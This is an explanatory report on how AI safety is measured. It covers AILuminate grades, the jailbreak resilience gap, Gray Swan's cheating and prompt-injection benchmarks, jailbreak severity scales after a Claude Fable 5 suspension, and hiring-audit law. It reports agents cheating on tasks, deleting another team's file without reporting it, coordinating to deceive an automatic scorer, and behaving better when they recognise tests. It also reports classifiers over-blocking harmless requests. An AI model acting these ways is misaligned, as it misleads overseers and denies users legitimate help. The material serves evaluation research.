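Suppose a chatbot gives 240 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 2%. If the reference rate is 1.6%, the ratio is 1.25 and the grade is Good. If better small models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the ratio becomes 2 and the same chatbot's grade falls to Fair. Because the standard rises over time, a grade means little without its date. The grade also shows only how the chatbot compares with small open models, not whether a 2% violation rate is acceptable.

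Like most safety benchmarks, AILuminate does not weight failures by severity in its overall grade, so 240 answers that help with weapons count the same as 240 pieces of legal advice without a disclaimer. The separate grade for weapons would show the difference, but MLCommons designed the overall grade for people without technical knowledge, who may not check the separate one. Severity ratings are meant to distinguish such failures.

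### The resilience gap

AILuminate's ordinary prompts do not cover attacks by skilled users, so MLCommons built a second benchmark for jailbreaks. It scores a chatbot's safety on ordinary prompts, then again with a standard set of jailbreaks, using the same judges both times. The drop in score is called the resilience gap. If the score is the share of safe answers, a chatbot that falls from 98% to 78% has a gap of 20 points, and its violation rate rises elevenfold, from 2% to 22%.

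In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons reports that all 39 text models it tested scored lower under attack than in ordinary testing. Their scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them received a lower grade. Five models that also accept images fell by an average of 25.27 points. These results come from a draft version of the benchmark.

A chatbot with a smaller gap between its safety scores before and during an attack can still be less safe. One that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of 5 points, and one that falls from 99% to 85% has a gap of 14, but the second is safer both before and during the attack. Readers comparing gaps therefore need both scores for each chatbot.

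The gap also depends on which attacks MLCommons includes. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts automatically and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others. A fixed set of attacks can therefore favour systems that happen to resist them, and it understates what a persistent attacker could do.

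Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and found that even the length of the conversation can change the result. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with single messages and 73% in longer exchanges, while Amazon's Nova Lite did 35 points better in the longer ones. Turning on reasoning also cut the success rate of longer attacks against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 points, so a published score may not apply to the same model as a customer has configured it.

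### What Gray Swan measures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more kinds of behaviour than AILuminate. Its 17 benchmarks cover safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, flattery of users, manipulative "dark patterns" and ideological bias. Others test agents, including one for reward hacking, or cheating, and one for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.

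Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the test items private. They also collect attacks through public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model.

In one cheating scenario, an agent must free up space in file storage shared by several teams. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. For each of the 20 models it has tested, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages those shares.

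| Benchmark | What the score measures | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Chemical misuse | Chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | Chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
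| Prompt injection | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

A model's rank can change a lot from one benchmark to another. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on the cheating benchmark, with Google's Gemini 4 models behind them at 8.0% to 19.5%. But Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon came first and second on prompt injection. A company might reasonably choose one model for an agent that reads customers' emails and another for an agent that maintains its software.

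The percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks because their denominators differ. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% already allows the attacker 15 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical misuse is 1.4%, but if each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 19% of the time.

### How precise the cheating rates are

Suppose Gray Swan had run each of the 25 scenarios once and a model had cheated twice. The observed rate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26%. If the true rate were 26%, the chance of the model cheating at most twice in 25 independent runs would be only about 2.5%, which is also roughly the chance of it cheating at least twice if the true rate were 1%. Any rate between 1% and 26% is reasonably consistent with the result.

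Gray Swan used more runs than this. Faisal reports that it ran each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. The total was probably higher. With exactly five runs per scenario, each instance of cheating would add 0.8 percentage points to the average, so every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% fits that pattern, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% do not, so some scenarios probably had several variants.

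The five runs of each scenario aren't independent tests. If all 125 runs were independent, the interval around 8% for a model that cheated in 10 of them would narrow to about 4% to 14%. But a model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would also score 8%, and repeating the same scenarios wouldn't show what it would do in a new situation.

The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Opus 5.5's rate is clearly lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, but the order of the top models is much less certain. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% represents one instance of cheating in 125 independent runs, its interval extends to about 4.4%, above the observed rate for Opus 5.5.

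Even small differences could matter in use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that had 50 opportunities a day and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat about once every two and a half days.

AILuminate has much less sampling error because single questions are quick to run, so it can use thousands of them. With 240 violations in 12,000 answers, the violation rate is 2%, and the 95% interval is about 1.8% to 2.3%.

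### Errors by the judges

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges to be AILuminate's largest source of error. MLCommons designed the panel of judges to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the same bias affects the reference system.

The bias doesn't cancel out completely, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose the judges miss 5% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% would get a measured rate of

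0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%.

A reference system with a true rate of 2% would get about 3.9%. The measured ratio would then be 0.76, which is graded Good, instead of the true ratio of 0.5, which is graded Very Good. A chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 2%, so it could not be graded Excellent. To award that grade reliably, the judges would have to flag fewer than one harmless answer in 1,000.

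Cheating by agents can be harder to judge than a chatbot's answer, because someone has to decide whether a shortcut breaks the intent of the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective at detecting cheating on programming problems, but only in unambiguous cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so it plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect when a model exploits one. This makes detection more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

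### Other threats to validity

Both organisations keep their test items secret so that developers can't train models on them. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting, where a system does better on familiar prompts than on new ones. It can also compare a chatbot's results on the practice and official sets. Because MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, the chatbot should have about the same violation rate on each. If the rate was 0.5% on the practice set and 2% on the official one, the developer had probably tuned the chatbot to the practice prompts.

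Keeping test items secret doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. For example, a model that cheats in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and never cheats in those, would have a measured cheating rate of 2%. A model could recognise the style of a test without having seen the items, and AILuminate's prompts may be easy to recognise because contractors wrote them to fit hazard categories.

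Agents can already reason about how people test them. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a hacking test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic scenarios. They could also compare a model's test results with records of its behaviour in ordinary use, but usually only the developer has those records.

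A safety score can also rise because models become more capable. A better model may make fewer factual mistakes, for example, and so score higher on a truthfulness test even if its developer did no work on safety. In a 2024 study, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across dozens of models. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. Gray Swan's results give some evidence against this explanation for at least part of the tracker. If cheating and prompt injection scores both mainly reflected capability, models would rank in much the same order on both, but Google's models rank differently on the two.

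A developer can also lower a harm score by making its chatbot refuse more requests, including harmless ones. If the judges were accurate, a chatbot that refused every AILuminate prompt would earn a grade of Excellent. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, addresses this by pairing each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It publishes an over-refusal score, based on the harmless requests a model declines, beside the score for harmful answers. It still ranks models by the harm score alone, so readers have to check the over-refusal score to see whether a highly ranked model also refuses many harmless requests.

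MLCommons has been open about such problems. The team behind an earlier version of AILuminate listed flaws that could give people a false sense of safety, and this list inspired a method for scoring benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies the method to AILuminate and records the flaws its developers found, including those they had not fixed.

### Who uses the scores

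AILuminate and the tracker are mainly at the first level of uptake, where organisations report a metric. MLCommons intends its overall grade to help people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system, but this intention isn't evidence that buyers use it. xAI once tied releases to a limit on MASK, but a developer with a poor AILuminate grade or a high cheating rate can still release its model.

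Government bodies have worked with both organisations. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation are helping MLCommons develop a Chinese-language test. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a paper with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The paper used data from a public contest in which participants attacked AI agents. This research cooperation doesn't commit the US or UK government to using the tracker's scores.

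MLCommons says its jailbreak benchmark aligns with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can use its resilience gap as evidence in the risk assessment that the standard requires. But the standard was published in 2023, before MLCommons introduced the resilience gap, so it does not require companies to measure it.

Developers can ignore these scores, so they have little reason to fight them, and the open disagreement is mostly about method. Cisco argues that single-message tests, which are basic to AILuminate's design, cannot replace tests of longer conversations. The nonprofit FAR.AI launched a competing leaderboard in July 2026 that measures safeguards partly by how much it costs to defeat them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak that worked on most requests in a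 dangerous field cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

A cost is easier than a percentage to relate to a real attacker, although the cost will fall as attack tools improve. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that it says any leading model should withstand because they are already public and some developers already defend against them.

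Developers have also tried comparing models without an outside evaluator. OpenAI reports that in 2025 it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. A knowledgeable rival therefore checked each company's models, but the two companies still controlled the tests and the publication of the results.

### Funding and conflicts of interest

MLCommons is a business association under American tax law, not a charity. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped to write AILuminate, so companies with AI models to grade had a part in designing the grades. One of AILuminate's three chairs works at Google. As safeguards, MLCommons has a mixed board, makes decisions by consensus, and uses a panel of judges rather than a single model, which might favour its own developer's systems. When MLCommons chose its prompt suppliers, six members scored the proposals and a seventh managed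 the process without scoring.

Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In its tests, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were generally more vulnerable than closed models. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises safety training for companies that build open-weight models, so Gray Swan publishes poor scores for these models and also sells safety training to their developers.

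Gray Swan also has close ties to some of the companies at the top of its rankings. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that helped design one of its contests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI models took the first four places on the cheating test. These connections don't show that the results are biased. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and test environment, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they can't judge whether the scenarios are fair to every developer while the test items remain private.

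## Severity ratings for jailbreaks after the Claude Fable 5 suspension

A benchmark can measure how much less safely a chatbot behaves under attack, as MLCommons does with its resilience gap, but it doesn't show how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and Anthropic had to take its two newest models offline. In response, Anthropic and then an industry body proposed scales for rating jailbreak severity.

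### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models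 within 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent an order under export-control law that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model.

The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the underlying powers with publicly accessible AI systems in mind.

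Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The reported conditions did not specify how severe a jailbreak would have to be for him to do so.

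### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made it in public. Sacks said the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

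Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as "narrow" and "non-universal". A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and Anthropic said that no tester had found one for Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

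Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Although Anthropic ran the tests itself, they are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the report recorded only what one team got from Fable 5 on the software it tried. Someone else might have obtained more.

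The two accounts are also less contradictory than they sound. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Someone can therefore defeat a classifier and get only routine defensive work, which Anthropic says is what happened. Sacks was right that a barrier had failed, but that alone didn't establish how much of Mythos's ability had become available.

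The government may have had other reasons to act. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. A severity rating for Amazon's jailbreak would not have settled either concern.

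A shared severity scale would have given developers and governments a common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to describe severity, so developers couldn't agree on which findings were most urgent and governments had no standard for when to act. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was offline, also described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

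Scoring systems did exist. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, combines four fractions into a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity).

In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers averaging 80% for fidelity, scores 6.95. None of these four inputs compares the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere, which is the comparison Anthropic's defence relied on.

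### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic had published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

- *Capability gain.* How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works.
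- *Breadth.* On how many targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation.* How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? The less it takes, the higher the score.
- *Discoverability.* How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, can score 0.

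The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Assessors can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. An assessor might raise it because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because no fix is possible in the near term, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others. The rule prevents a company with a model on sale from arguing for a lower level after the scores produce a high total. However, the company can still give low scores on the axes, since those also depend on judgement.

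Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that countless other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model just before then and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe because the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

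This moving baseline keeps developers from spending time on jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. But because the scale measures only the danger a jailbreak adds, ratings can fall even as the total danger rises. Uplift trials and risk thresholds have the same problem. Suppose six companies have equally capable models, five with strong safeguards and a sixth, newly released, with hardly any. The sixth model leaves attackers better off, but jailbreaking any of the other five now gives them nothing they can't get from it, so the severity of those jailbreaks falls to zero.

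The draft gives very different results for the events of June depending on whose account the assessor accepts. The capability gain was zero or close to it if Anthropic was right that widely available models could do the same, but near the maximum if Sacks was right that the jailbreak opened up Mythos's abilities. The scale could not have shown which account was right, but it would have directed attention to something a third party could test, namely what an attacker could do with the jailbroken Fable 5 but not with a model such as GPT-5.5.

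Anthropic had an obvious interest in making capability gain decisive, since its own defence depended on it. But the think tank CNAS had proposed similar criteria four days before Anthropic outlined its own. CNAS would judge a jailbreak by what it unlocks, how universal it is, how widely people can obtain it, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for one message, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. It would also rate a jailbreak as less severe if the abilities it unlocks are already available. The main difference is that CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk themselves.

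### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In June, Anthropic said it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The framework that appeared in November came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

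| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of attacks | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Special role of capability gain | A score of zero ends the assessment | A floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
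| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The forum rates each factor from 0 to 3. It groups the first two under severity and the other two under likelihood, then adds the two groups' results. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if it lets the model carry out attacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. It gets 3 for scope if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software.

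The forum treats capability gain as the most important factor and uses it to limit how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. Capability gain has less influence in Anthropic's draft, where a score of zero ends the assessment but each point above zero adds no more to the total than a point for discoverability.

The forum's baseline also changes with what is already available to attackers. For example, criminals can pay for an attack that floods a website with traffic until it fails. A jailbreak that gets a model to launch such an attack scores zero for capability gain unless the attack is better than the ones on sale. The forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

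Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. In the meantime, the forum advises against relying on the ratings. A common scale should at least lead two companies to give the same jailbreak the same rating, and it is too early to tell whether this one would.

### What happened to CVSS

Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Before CVSS, software companies and security organisations used their own scales, so customers could not easily compare a "critical" flaw in one product with a "severe" flaw in another. An advisory council to the US government launched CVSS in 2005, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, took over maintaining it. The US government's public database of software flaws published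 the scores, so anyone could use them for free.

Government rules then increased the influence of CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that for years federal agencies set their deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by CVSS score, and that much of the private sector followed. Scores that had been used to describe flaws thus came to determine what security staff did each week.

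One criticism of CVSS concerns the arithmetic. Its ratings are ordinal, like finishing places in a race, which show who came first but not by how much. In 2018 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that CVSS turns such ratings into numbers and combines them with a formula that nobody had properly justified. Anthropic's draft has the same weakness. Suppose two jailbreaks get these invented scores:

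| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both totals are 6, so both jailbreaks start at the same level. But A gives attackers the output of an expert, while B gives them slightly more than they could already get. Adding the scores would be sound if a point on any axis always multiplied the danger by the same amount, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic in spirit. But if a point of capability gain multiplied the danger by ten and a point on any other axis only doubled it, A would be 125 times as dangerous as B. An assessor could raise A's level by judgement, and the forum's floor and ceiling should also help to separate such cases, but the forum's scores are still ordinal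 ratings added together.

The other main criticism is that people mistake severity for risk. A CVSS base score reflects how bad a flaw is in theory. It doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet, or what the computer does. Log4Shell has had the maximum score of 10 since 2021, even on machines that no attacker can reach. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

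Security teams have since added other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that sorts flaws by the decision they require.

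The jailbreak scales include more than a CVSS base score does, such as how easily attackers can find and use a technique, but they don't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak is a far greater risk in the agent, and only the organisation using the model knows which one it has. Few organisations adjusted CVSS scores to fit their own systems, so Resilient Cyber expects that most won't adjust jailbreak ratings either.

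Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies controlling the scale used to rate their own products, and would prefer that an independent body control it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project.

### Blocked in over 99% of cases

Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It announced that Fable 5 now blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". It said the model might give some information in the remaining cases, but too little to help an attacker.

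Anthropic produced the 99% figure. In its announcement, it wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI verified the 99%, but Anthropic attributed only the general judgement to CAISI.

The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or how much they varied. By the rule of three, a claim of more than 99% would need about 300 independent tests without a failure. With one failure, it would need about 470.

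Even if the true rate is exactly 99%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The 99% figure does not include the effect of Anthropic's other defences against this, such as monitoring for patterns of misuse. A success would also matter little if Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine work.

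The 99% figure's greatest limitation is that it covers only one technique. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The figure does not cover techniques like these, or ones that nobody has found yet.

FAR.AI tested a much wider range of attacks and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes how more than 60 publicly documented techniques were combined into 1,500 attacks on each model. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A narrow jailbreak like the one in Amazon's report would not have met that definition, so FAR.AI's result and the 99% figure concern different weaknesses.

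FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one has elicited help with cyberattacks from that model. Testing a model against known techniques can show that it resists them, but not that it will resist a new one that a skilled person invents.

### The cost in harmless requests

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no false positive rate. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example of this, a request for recent research on jailbreaks.

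False positives can greatly outnumber the attacks that a classifier stops, because most requests are harmless. This hypothetical example compares two settings for the same classifier, assuming that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful.

| | Narrow safety margin | Wide safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 2% | 10% |
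| Harmful requests that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 99,900 |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 79,920 more harmless ones, or about 8,900 for each harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if the nine requests would help someone attack a power grid, but not if they would reveal a flaw that any scanner can find. A developer therefore needs some idea of severity to decide how wide to make the margin.

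Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing a way to exploit a flaw. They should allow many low-risk requests, but Anthropic accepts that they block a large share of these as part of the safety margin. They should also allow benign work, such as fixing known flaws, but sometimes block it by mistake. Searching for flaws can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same ones, so the classifiers have to apply the same changing baseline as the severity scale.

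The suspension gave Anthropic a reason to err on the side of blocking requests. Another reported jailbreak could lead the government to reimpose its controls, whereas a programmer whose harmless request is blocked can only complain or use another product. A severity scale would reduce this pressure only if officials agreed not to act on low-rated jailbreaks.

Anthropic had been even more cautious about biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Students and patients with ordinary biology questions got answers from a weaker model. A narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, and Anthropic chose to release the model for other uses in the meantime.

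On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that, in the company's own testing, cut the number of biology-related requests Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users should notice the difference most when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

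The 85% figure is a reduction in blocking, not a false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless biology requests that users make. It also doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, because a developer could achieve the same reduction either by teaching a classifier to distinguish requests better or by making it more permissive. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but it did not publish the rate at which it does so. Fable 5 continued to pass on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use it for their research.

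## Laws that require measurement and the auditors who check it

Anthropic itself chose, calculated and published the 99% figure for Claude Fable 5, and developers produce most other AI safety metrics the same way. A law can instead prescribe the metric, as New York City's does for hiring software. It can also let companies choose their own metrics but require them to disclose their choices, as California and the European Union do for the most powerful AI models. Both kinds of law depend on someone outside the company checking the results. In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI under terms that many AI safety researchers considered too restrictive.

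### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Although the law concerns discrimination rather than physical safety, it is a rare case of a government requiring companies to calculate and publish a particular number about an AI system. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

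An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The impact ratio for women is

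20% / 30% ≈ 0.67.

American employment lawyers use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. Local Law 144 does not enforce this or any other threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. If it selected 90% of men and 80% of women, the gap would still be ten percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.89. An employer could therefore improve its ratio by having the tool reject fewer people and leaving more of the choice to recruiters, whose decisions the audit doesn't cover. When there are few applicants, a handful of selections can also change the ratio substantially. If only 30 women applied and the tool selected six of them (20%), selecting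 two more would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.89.

Local Law 144 audits cover only race and sex, so they do not measure age bias. According to *Null Compliance*, the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the federal employment regulator settled involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

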